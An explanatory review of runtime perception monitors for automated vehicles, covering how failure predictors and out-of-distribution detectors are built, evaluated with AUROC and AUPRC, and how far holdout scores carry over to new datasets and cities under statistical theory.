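# How well learned perception monitors carry over to new driving datasets and cities

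## What a perception monitor does and how it is usually tested

Automated vehicles rely on perception models, neural networks that turn camera images and laser scans (lidar) into a description of the road and of the people and vehicles on it. These networks make mistakes, and in 2018 an automated Uber vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and the pedestrian died. A perception monitor is a second learned component that judges the output of the perception model (the monitored model) while it runs. The monitor gives a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold.

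Human annotators have already marked the cars and pedestrians in a recorded dataset, which makes it easy to tell when the monitored model is wrong. These labels don't exist while a car is driving, so the monitor must estimate the error from other evidence. It learns to do this from recorded data, and researchers usually test it on frames they held back from the same recordings. A good score on those frames may or may not hold in a city that isn't in the recordings.

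### One frame, from camera to alarm

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) describes a monitor for an object detector that finds people and cars. The detector passes each camera frame through its backbone, a stack of filtering layers. The last layer outputs a set of number grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The detector uses these grids to draw boxes around objects, with a class and a confidence for each box. The monitor computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each grid, joins these numbers into one list and feeds it to a small classifier, which outputs the probability that the detector has failed on that frame.

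To get examples of failure for the classifier, Rahman and colleagues ran the trained detector on labelled images outside its training set and computed the mean average precision (mAP) of each frame, which falls when the detector misses an object, reports one that is not there or puts a box in the wrong place. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the total area the two cover. They labelled frames below a limit λ as failures and the rest as successes, setting λ at a percentile of the per-frame scores so that the worst *k* per cent of frames were failures by construction. A failure is therefore one of this detector's worst frames in this dataset, and is not necessarily dangerous. The same limit could mark far more or far fewer frames in another dataset.

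The car's designers decide how it responds to an alarm. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a review by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, gives two examples. In Level 3 automation, the car can hand control back to a human who is standing by. In Level 4, where the car must cope without one, it can perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a safe stop. A milder design might only slow the car until the monitor's score drops. Each of these responses has a downside when the alarm is false, so a monitor that flags everything is useless.

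Monitors also differ in their inputs. Yatbaz and colleagues list the raw sensor data, the monitored model's internal values (as in the example above), its final output, and mixtures of these.

### Out-of-distribution detectors and failure predictors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. It learns from ordinary training frames and needs no examples of the monitored model's errors. In a simple example from aviation, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of every training image for a runway detector. Their monitor flags a new image if any of the four values falls in the extreme tail of the training values. It can do this before the runway detector runs.

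A failure predictor, which much of the literature calls introspection, learns from frames labelled by whether the monitored model failed or succeeded on them. It usually outputs a probability of failure. The monitor of Rahman and colleagues is one example. Creating the training labels requires running the monitored model on annotated data and marking its mistakes, so the predictor learns the mistakes that this model makes on that data.

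Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, built both kinds of monitor for the same model, LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. For the OOD detector, they compressed LaneSegNet's internal features for each frame into a shorter vector *z* and fitted a probability density *p* to the vectors of the training frames. A new frame's score is −log *p*(*z*), which is high where training frames were rare. They then used lane errors only to choose the threshold. For the failure predictor, they labelled a frame a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones, and trained a small network to predict that label from the same kind of features.

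Researchers use different terms for these monitors. Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for methods that look at the input alone. They call any method that reads the monitored model's features or outputs "out-of-model-scope" monitoring, even if it never learned from errors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly argues that detectors built on features or confidences test whether the network's response is unusual, not whether the input came from a different distribution. Sorting monitors by training signal avoids this disagreement, since it is normally clear whether a monitor learned from errors.

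### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

OOD detection assumes that a network does well on frames like its training data and badly on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) challenges this assumption by distinguishing the inputs that resemble the training data from the inputs that the network gets right, called the model scope. The two sets overlap, but neither contains the other.

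An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the inputs that a perception system gets wrong. If an object detector trained in dry weather still finds every car on its first wet street, an OOD alarm takes a working system out of service unnecessarily. The same object detector might miss a child half hidden by a parked van on a street the car has recorded fifty times, and even a perfect OOD detector would not catch that error because nothing about the frame is new. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that classifiers usually get even some of their own training samples wrong.

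How often an out-of-distribution (OOD) frame leads to an error depends on what is new about the frame. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, distinguish semantic shift, where new kinds of object appear (such as a kangaroo, for a network trained on city traffic), from covariate shift, where familiar objects look different because of light, weather or style. A classifier with no class for kangaroos cannot classify one correctly, so an OOD alarm is always justified in that case. Under covariate shift, the network may or may not still give correct results. A new city brings some of both, though covariate shift presumably matters more for cars, people and lane markings.

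Researchers can test an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on whether it separates frames of dataset A from frames of dataset B, or on whether it separates the monitored model's errors from its successes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated these as separate problems, although it used the network's confidence in its top answer as the score for both. Only the second test measures protection from errors, because a detector can get a perfect score on the first by recognising a different camera.

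### The metrics, on one hundred frames

Take 100 test frames, on ten of which the monitored model fails, and a monitor with a fixed threshold. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No failure | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of frames that are failures, here 10 per cent. The miss rate is the share of failures that raise no alarm, here 2 of 10, or 20 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-failures that do raise one, here 18 of 90, or 20 per cent. At two frames a second, that is about 22 false alarms a minute if every frame counts separately.

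All three figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The order is right in the 576 pairs (8 × 72) with the failure above the threshold and the non-failure below it, and wrong in the 36 pairs (2 × 18) where the positions are reversed. In the other 288 pairs, both scores are on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which is higher. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96. Nor does an AUROC alone give the miss rate on the road. If every score rises by the same amount in a new city, the AUROC stays the same even though the old threshold is now in the wrong place.

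The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, which many papers report as average precision) brings in precision, the share of alarms that are justified. Recall is one minus the miss rate. In the table precision is 8 of 26, or 31 per cent. With prevalence π, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*].

If half of the frames were failures, the same 20 per cent rates would give a precision of 80 per cent. If one frame in a hundred were a failure, they would give about 4 per cent. The monitor ranks frames equally well in all these cases. The chance level of AUPRC also depends on how common failures are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validation metrics, notes that a random classifier's average precision equals the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore well above chance where 10 per cent of frames are failures, but no better than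 chance where half of them are.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that receiver operating characteristic plots can mislead when failures are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate over many ordinary frames can produce far more false alarms than real ones. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common conclusion that AUPRC is the better metric for rare events. They prove that AUROC weights every correction of a wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to corrections near the top of the ranking, which under strong imbalance can favour whichever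 subgroup has more positives. Tuning a monitor for AUPRC on two cities at once could therefore favour the city with more failures.

AUROC is safer than AUPRC for comparing one monitor across two datasets, because a change in failure prevalence alone does not affect it. AUPRC can rise on the new dataset merely because the monitored model fails more often there, so it needs to be reported with the prevalence. Neither metric replaces the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the car would use.

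### The datasets

Monitor researchers use a few public driving datasets. The figures below for nuScenes and Argoverse 2 come from *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of how both datasets split their frames into training and test sets.

| Dataset | Where the frames come from | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Real roads | Camera images and lidar scans |
| Cityscapes | Real streets | Images for segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class |
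| BDD100K | Real roads | Driving videos; the labels include people and cars |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore, about 5 km² | Camera images and lidar scans; 1,000 sequences, 40,000 labelled key frames at two per second |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities, about 17 km² | Sensors similar to those of nuScenes; 1,000 labelled sequences of about 15 seconds |
| NAVSIM | Recorded drives | A benchmark for models that plan the car's path |
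| Mapillary Vistas | Real streets | Images for segmentation |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | Computer graphics | A synthetic counterpart to KITTI |
| CARLA | A driving simulator | Whatever scenes a researcher sets up, so the amount and type of data vary by study |

### Six ways to keep training and test data apart

A monitor's source is the data it was trained on, and a target is different data it is later used on. An in-source holdout is test data set aside from the same dataset, city or simulator that supplied the training data. A cross-domain test uses a dataset, city or simulator that supplied no training data. Several kinds of test fall between the easiest holdout and the hardest cross-domain test, roughly in the following order of severity.

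| Separation | What test frames still share with training frames | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | The drive, the street, often nearly the whole image | In-source holdout |
| Separate drives | Streets, city, sensors, labelling rules | In-source holdout |
| Separate places | City, sensors, labelling rules | In-source holdout |
| Separate cities | Sensors, labelling rules | Cross-domain test |
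| Separate datasets | Real images and, usually, some object classes | Cross-domain test |
| Simulator against road | Some object classes | Cross-domain test |

Splitting data by random frames gives the weakest test because a camera records many frames a second, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. *FLINT* (2026), which trains small networks to judge whether off-road terrain is passable, splits its data by run so that near-duplicates of the validation frames don't end up in the training set. A practitioner interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling the images from all vehicles and randomly assigning 70 per cent to training and 30 per cent to validation. Rahman and colleagues also divided their images at random, using 60 per cent to train the detector, 20 per cent to train the monitor and 20 per cent to test it. They used every KITTI image, so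 neighbouring frames could end up in both the training and test sets, but they took only one frame from each BDD100K video, which removes that problem for BDD100K.

Assigning whole drives to either training or test keeps neighbouring frames together, but the two sets can still share streets. The standard splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 keep each sequence on one side, yet the same locations appear on both sides. A network can then do well by recognising a junction it saw in training. A place-disjoint split prevents this by keeping every test location out of the training data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* creates such splits by dividing each city's map into regions by hand, with a balance of residential, commercial and industrial zones on each side. Dario and colleagues did the equivalent for landing images by keeping all pictures of a runway together, with 22 runways for training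 and 5 for validation.

Withholding a city changes the road layout, signs, traffic and light all at once, while the sensors and labels stay the same. A split labelled "separate cities" may still use the same city for training and testing, though, so the label needs checking. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* also offers city-wise folds, but it divides Singapore by district to even out their sizes, because Boston alone holds 55 per cent of the nuScenes samples. One fold trains on Boston and Singapore's One-North district and tests on Queenstown and Holland Village, which are also in Singapore, so by the strict definition it is still an in-source holdout. The Argoverse 2 folds do keep cities whole.

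A second dataset usually adds a different camera, mounting position and set of labelling rules, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the new location caused the drop. The ranking is also loose here, because two datasets from neighbouring towns may resemble each other more than two cities within one dataset. Simulated data adds the artificial look of rendered images or scans. Li and colleagues describe studies that inserted objects from the CARLA simulator into real KITTI lidar scans as out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. They also describe the objection that such objects differ from real ones in signal intensity and in how other objects block them from view. A detector could respond to those artefacts regardless of what the object is.

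The transfer gap is a monitor's in-source holdout score minus its cross-domain score. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 in-source and 0.70 cross-domain has a gap of 0.15. If the holdout frames were chosen at random, near-duplicates of training frames may have inflated the in-source score. A place-disjoint split would then shrink the gap without any change in the monitor's cross-domain performance. The gap also doesn't measure how much accuracy the monitored model itself loses in a new place. A detector can get much worse in another city while its monitor still ranks the errors correctly, or stay accurate while its monitor gets worse.

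## Statistical theory: what a holdout score guarantees

A holdout score estimates how well a monitor will perform on new frames. Statistical theory gives an exact margin of error for this estimate if the held-out frames are independent and come from the same distribution as the frames on the road. Driving data usually violates both conditions, and the effect on the guarantee depends on which one fails and how.

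### Independent frames from the right distribution

Suppose the monitor and its threshold are fixed, and a researcher draws *n* frames independently from everything the car will see in use. On each frame the monitor's decision is either right or wrong. Let *p* be its true error rate and *p̂* the error rate on the *n* frames. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that they differ by *t* or more:

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

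With 4,000 frames, the right-hand side equals 5 per cent when *t* is 0.021. A monitor that errs on 10 per cent of the test frames therefore has a true error rate between 7.9 and 12.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound holds for any monitor, however it works inside.

The margin is wider for the miss rate, because only failures count towards it. If 10 per cent of the 4,000 frames are failures, the miss rate is estimated from 400 frames and has a margin of 6.8 percentage points. The false-alarm rate is estimated from the other 3,600 and has a margin of 2.3 points. To reduce the miss rate's margin to 2 points, the researcher would need about 4,600 failures, or 46,000 frames at the same prevalence.

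The bound also assumes that the monitor was chosen before anyone looked at the holdout. If a team tries 100 monitors on the same 4,000 frames and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once, and the margin on the overall error rate grows from 2.1 to 3.2 points. This is a small penalty compared with those described next.

Drawing frames from "everything the car will see" is the hard part. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, consider it very difficult to collect even an approximately independent and representative sample of such data. Recordings are finite while road scenes vary almost without limit, and the sample may differ systematically from the real distribution. Electric scooters, their example, are missing from many detection datasets because nobody foresaw them. Hoeffding's bound does not account for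 the error such omissions cause.

### Frames from the same drive

Consecutive frames share the weather, the light and often the same parked van. If the monitor misses a failure in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so the second frame adds little information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they measure it with the design effect,

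1 + (*k* − 1)*r*,

where *k* is the number of frames per drive and *r* is the correlation between the monitor's results on two frames of the same drive. The design effect is the factor by which the variance of the average grows compared with independent frames. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size.

If a holdout set has 200 frames from each of 20 drives, and frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. The 4,000 frames then carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and a confidence interval that ignores the correlation is ten times too narrow. Using 40 frames instead of 4,000 in Hoeffding's bound widens the margin on the error rate from 2.1 to 21 points. This margin is only a rough guide, because the bound assumes strict independence. A stricter calculation treats each drive's error rate as one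 observation, which leaves 20 observations and a margin of 30 points.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the equivalent number of independent frames depends heavily on it. At a correlation of 0.1, the same frames are equivalent to about 190 independent ones, and at 0.01, about 1,300. Researchers can estimate the correlation from their own test results if they have several drives and record which drive each frame came from.

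Recording longer drives barely increases the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.5, a drive of any length provides at most as much information as two independent frames. Doubling the length of all 20 drives leaves the effective sample size at 40, while spreading the original 4,000 frames over 40 shorter drives raises it to 79.

Correlation within drives makes a holdout score more uncertain but does not bias it. Streets that appear in both the training and test sets can bias the score upwards.

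### Why one city cannot show how much cities differ

Cities add another level of grouping. The monitor's miss rate in a given city is *μ* + *A*, where *μ* is the average over all cities and *A* is that city's departure from the average, with a standard deviation of *τ* across cities. A holdout from Boston estimates *μ* plus Boston's departure, and more drives in Boston make that estimate more precise. A company launching in Pittsburgh needs to know *μ* plus Pittsburgh's departure. If *τ* is 10 points and the two cities are random draws, the difference between their miss rates has a standard deviation of 14 points, which collecting more Boston data does not reduce.

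Boston data can't provide an estimate of *τ* either, because *τ* is the standard deviation between cities and Boston is only one city. Splitting Boston into districts gives the variation between districts, which may be much smaller than the variation between cities. A claim that the monitor will do about as well in Pittsburgh therefore depends on an assumption about *τ* that doesn't come from the data.

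Two cities give only a very poor estimate of *τ*. If the city departures follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *τ* runs from 0.45 to 32 times the standard deviation observed between the two cities. With six cities, it runs from 0.62 to 2.5 times the observed standard deviation. nuScenes covers two cities and Argoverse 2 covers six, so only Argoverse 2 could give an informative estimate of variation between cities, even if each city's own rate were known exactly.

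### How a new city can change the data

Covariate shift, one of several kinds of shift distinguished in the statistical literature, strictly means that how often each input occurs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) gives the example of a model trained in a city centre and tested in the mountains. For a monitor, the outcome is whether the monitored model fails.

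Covariate shift can change a monitor's overall rates even if the monitor behaves the same on each type of frame. Suppose it misses 10 per cent of failures by day and 60 per cent at night. If one failure in ten happens at night, the overall miss rate is 15 per cent. In a city where half of failures happen at night, it is 35 per cent.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) defines label shift as a change in how common each outcome is, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. For a monitor, this means that failures become rarer or more common but look the same as before. The miss rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same, but precision changes. A monitor that outputs a probability also becomes miscalibrated. If it was trained where 10 per cent of frames were failures and now works where 2 per cent are, a frame that it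 scores at 50 per cent has a true failure probability of about 16 per cent.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and outcome, is the most serious kind of shift for a monitor. A software update to the monitored model can cause it, because the model may now correctly process an image it used to get wrong. Switching to a dataset with different labelling rules can also cause it.

The type of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the monitored model and labelling rules are fixed, the full image largely determines whether the model fails, so a new city changes only how often each kind of image occurs. However, a monitor reduces the image to a few numbers and then to a single score. Images with the same score can differ in how likely the model is to fail on them, so if the mix of images at that score changes, the failure rate at that score can change too. Covariate shift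 for the image can therefore be concept shift for the score, so knowing that only the images have changed gives little assurance that the score still predicts failure as it did on the holdout data.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose that scores in the source city are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for non-failures and 2 for failures. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In a new city, every score shifts by the same amount, either up by 1 or down by 1, and the engineers keep the old threshold. The last column of the table assumes that 10 per cent of frames are failures.

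| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | AUROC | Share of all frames with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source city | 5% | 36% | 0.92 | 11% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 9% | 0.92 | 32% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.4% | 74% | 0.92 | 3% |

A paper that reported only AUROC would show no transfer gap, but a car still using the old threshold would either raise false alarms on a quarter of its good frames or miss three quarters of its failures.

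An OOD detector's alarm rate could easily rise in a new city, since most frames there may be unlike its training data. A fall in a monitor's alarm rate is more dangerous and harder to notice, because an operator could easily take a drop from 11 to 3 per cent as a sign that perception works well there.

The alarm rate alone can't show whether the monitor's scores have changed. A rise from 11 to 32 per cent could come from the upward move in the table, or from unchanged scores in a city where the monitored model fails on almost half of the frames. A fall to 3 per cent indicates that the scores have changed, because with unchanged scores the alarm rate could never drop below the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A smaller fall, say to 7 per cent, could come from changed scores or from a lower failure rate.

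One fix, which needs no labels, is to subtract the change in the average score from every score. This works for the shifts in the table, but the average also rises when failures become more common. If the share of failures rises from 10 to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, the average score rises by 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 then raises the miss rate from 36 to 52 per cent. Setting the threshold properly requires some labelled failures from the new city.

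### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error of a classifier in a target where it has no labelled data. Here the classifier *h* is the monitor with its threshold, and *H* is the set of alarm rules that training could have produced. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every rule in *H* satisfies

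*ε*_T(*h*) ≤ *ε*_S(*h*) + ½ *d̂* + 4√[(2*d* log(2*m*′) + log(2/*δ*)) / *m*′] + *λ*.

The left side is the target error, the share of target frames the monitor gets wrong. *ε*_S is the same share for source frames, which the holdout estimates.

The divergence *d̂* measures the difference between source and target that rules in *H* can detect. Any two rules in *H* disagree on some set of frames, which may make up a different share of the source than of the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference in share over all pairs of rules, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. Computing it requires no failure labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can compute a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source frames from target frames. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. If the relevant rules can separate the datasets perfectly, perhaps because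 the cameras differ, half the divergence reaches 1, which alone is enough for the bound to allow any target error.

The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from *m*′ unlabelled frames from each city. It grows with *d*, the VC dimension of *H*, which measures how flexible the set of rules is. A linear rule on nine numbers has a VC dimension of 10. With *m*′ at 100,000 and *δ* at 5 per cent, the term is still 0.20 for such a rule. For a monitor with a VC dimension of 1,000 it is almost 2, which makes the bound useless.

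Finally, *λ* is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in *H* achieves. Suppose blurred features accompany failures in the source because rain causes the blur, while the target camera has a softer lens that blurs every image harmlessly. If the monitor uses only blur, no single rule works well for both, so *λ* is large. If it also uses features that work in both places, *λ* can be small. Measuring *λ* requires labelled failures from the target, and Ben-David and colleagues simply expect it to be small in the cases where adaptation makes sense.

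Because this is an upper limit, the monitor may not get worse even when the value is large. A monitor with a small value can still miss many failures, since the error counts misses and false alarms together. If 10 per cent of frames are failures, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of 10 per cent but misses every failure.

Training features to look the same in both cities removes the divergence from the bound, but it can increase *λ* when failures are more common in one city than in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, the monitor raises alarms on the same share of frames in each. Suppose failures occur on 5 per cent of frames in one city and 20 per cent in the other. Whatever rule the monitor uses, its error rates in the two cities must then add up to at least 15 percentage points, so *λ* is at least that large.

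### What conformal prediction promises

Hoeffding's bound limits the error in the rates measured at a fixed threshold, whereas conformal prediction sets the threshold to meet a miss rate the engineer considers acceptable. For a target of 5 per cent, the engineer collects 19 failures that were not used in training, runs the monitor on them, and sets the threshold just below the lowest score. The monitor will miss a new failure only if its score is the lowest of the 20, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening if the new score is equally likely to hold any rank.

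Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply this to a driver warning system. A model predicts where nearby cars will be, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance to the nearest one is too small. They calibrate on unsafe situations alone, so the guarantee covers the miss rate but not the false alarm rate, which depends on how good the score is. A monitor that scores at random would meet the 5 per cent target by raising an alarm almost all the time.

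Conformal prediction requires surprisingly few failures. Luo and colleagues point out that even a fixed warning system that catches 30 dangerous situations out of 30 has not been shown to have a miss rate below 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Conformal prediction needs fewer failures because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 19 independent failures, about one calibration set in seven gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 10 per cent.

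The rank argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. A list of scores from Boston failures followed by one from a Pittsburgh failure is not exchangeable if Pittsburgh failures tend to score lower. In the threshold example, with a large calibration set, the conformal threshold for missing 5 per cent of failures would be 0.355. If all scores then fall by 1, the monitor misses 26 per cent of them.

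Barber and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. When the data points are independent, the guarantee weakens by no more than about 2*D* − *D*², where *D* is the total variation distance between the calibration and test data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For the drop of 1 in the example, *D* is 0.38 and the limit is 62 points, while the actual loss is 21. The limit is therefore loose, and calculating it requires knowing how much the new city's data differ from the calibration data. Their method can give less weight to calibration points that probably differ more from the test point, such as old ones, but the engineer has to fix the weights in advance. Adaptive versions instead adjust the threshold as outcomes come in.

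For data that are dependent over time, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) keeps the ordinary method and subtracts explicit penalties from the guaranteed coverage. Luo and colleagues note that snippets of a new drive can depend on each other even when each one is exchangeable with the calibration data. Each failure then has a low chance of going unnoticed, but misses may cluster. They think this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, and more to a company with a large fleet. On two real driving datasets, they found that misses were not highly correlated.

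### Treating cities as the sample

A guarantee for a new city is possible if whole cities, not frames, are exchangeable. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method for this. The method gives each of *K* calibration groups (here, cities) a weight of 1/(*K* + 1), divided equally among its observations, and places the remaining 1/(*K* + 1) at infinity to represent the unseen group.

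With one calibration city, half of the weight is at infinity, so only a monitor that always raises an alarm can guarantee catching more than 50 per cent of failures. Two cities allow a guarantee of 67 per cent, six allow 86 per cent, and a guarantee of 95 per cent requires 19. The monitor must not have trained on any of the calibration cities, so a team that calibrates on all six cities in Argoverse 2 has to train it in other cities.

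*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) aims for a stronger guarantee, which covers a chosen share of all observations in the new environment. One of its methods leaves out each environment in turn, fits a model on the rest and records the errors on the one left out. It then takes a high quantile of the errors within each environment, and a high quantile of those values across environments. This again requires 19 environments for 95 per cent confidence in the result, and four for 80 per cent.

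A few labelled observations from the new city can help. Mallick and colleagues developed a method that uses some of this early data to adjust the scores to the new group, here a city, and the rest for calibration. Their proof assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its distribution. This is doubtful for failures, because the monitored model may fail differently in cities where it fails often. It is also doubtful that cities are exchangeable. Companies choose where to launch, often for good weather or wide roads, so the next city isn't a random draw from the same pool as the last ones.

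### When out-of-distribution data can be detected

The results so far apply to any monitor that compares a score with a threshold. OOD detectors have the added difficulty of training without any examples of what they must detect. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a learning method can succeed without such examples. They call OOD detection learnable if a single method approaches the best available detector as its training data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

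If all pairs are allowed, no such method exists for any set of detectors worth considering, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose a plain stretch of grey motorway occurs in both. Whether to flag it depends on how much of the data encountered on the road is unfamiliar, which can't be learned from the training data. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so the problem remains even without a threshold.

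Fang and colleagues show that, even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their more useful result covers a finite number of familiar distributions, which fits the practice of training on a few datasets. In that case, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the best result on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. They conclude that detection can work on images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

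Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered this picture too pessimistic. They used a weaker definition of learnability, in which the required number of training samples can depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, it isn't enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap if there is no minimum distance between them. But if every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance from all familiar ones, a detector can accept whatever falls within that distance of a training sample and flag the rest. Detection is also learnable when the two kinds of input don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

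A new city probably meets these conditions only in part. Many of its frames look like frames from the old city, so the distributions overlap, and some of the unfamiliar frames are close to familiar ones. Fang and colleagues also define unfamiliar data as objects from unknown classes, which are only part of what is new in a new city. Their theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee but don't prove that a detector must fail there. Any particular detector has to be justified by tests on data like the data it will encounter.

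### When a holdout score is fair or too low

A holdout score fairly estimates a monitor's performance if the car will drive where the test data came from. A shuttle that serves one district with the same vehicles, cameras and software is close to this case. The test drives should be a random sample of its trips across seasons and hours, with enough separate drives to keep the margin of error acceptable. The engineers should choose the monitor and its threshold before testing on these drives.

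A holdout score can also remain accurate after a move to a new city. The miss rate and false-alarm rate carry over if only prevalence changes, or if the city differs in ways that don't affect the monitor's output. Barber and colleagues make this point about prediction errors, noting that a large change in the inputs may reduce coverage only slightly if it concerns features the model doesn't use. Facades and shop signs may look completely different in the new city, but a monitor that responds mainly to glare and to small, distant objects would hardly be affected.

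A holdout score can also underestimate how well a monitor will perform in a new city. Developers often fill their test sets with night scenes, rain and rare objects because those cases worry them. In the day-and-night example, a holdout in which half of the failures happen at night gives a miss rate of 35 per cent, but the same monitor would miss only 15 per cent in a city where nine failures in ten happen by day. Errors in the source labels also tend to lower the score, because they cause some correct decisions to be counted as wrong. Failures may also be easier to recognise in the new city if the monitored model fails in cruder ways there. If failures score 3 on average instead of 2, while other frames stay at 0, AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.98 and the transfer gap is negative.

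## Tests within one dataset, and what changes when places are kept apart

Statistical theory explains why a holdout score might not hold in a new city, but the size of the drop has to be measured in experiments. Most experiments on monitors use a single dataset. Two monitor studies from 2026 are examples, and neither keeps the training streets out of the test set. Researchers have measured the effect of streets shared between training and test sets in driving and mapping models, but not in monitors.

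### A monitor that uses several layers

Rahman and colleagues' monitor uses only the last layer of the object detector's backbone. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a failure predictor, Layer Feature Attention, that uses four layers. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger patterns, so mistakes on small or half-hidden objects may leave traces in earlier layers that are gone by the last. Layer Feature Attention averages each grid of numbers in a layer into one number, which produces a list for each layer, and converts the four lists to the same length. A small attention network, which learns how much weight to give each layer, then combines the lists into a failure score.

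Keser and Knoll count a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least one annotated vehicle or person. False detections don't count. They trained the detector on one part of the data, ran it on a second part to collect mistakes for training the monitor, and tested the monitor on a third. They did this for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and for DETR, which outputs all its boxes in one step.

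| Test data | Monitored model | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.91 | 21% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 20% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.80 | 13% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 3% |

The highest and lowest AUROC come from different datasets and different detectors. With the same detector, AUROC is lower on BDD100K, by 0.11 for DETR and 0.13 for Faster R-CNN. Failures were harder to predict on BDD100K, where weather and light vary more, but this isn't a transfer gap because Keser and Knoll trained a separate monitor for each dataset.

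The way Keser and Knoll split KITTI may also have made that test easier. They divided the 7,481 labelled images 60/20/20, following earlier work, but don't state whether they kept images from the same drive together. If they assigned images at random, as Rahman and colleagues did, their score of 0.91 comes from the weakest kind of holdout. For BDD100K, Keser and Knoll used the official partitions.

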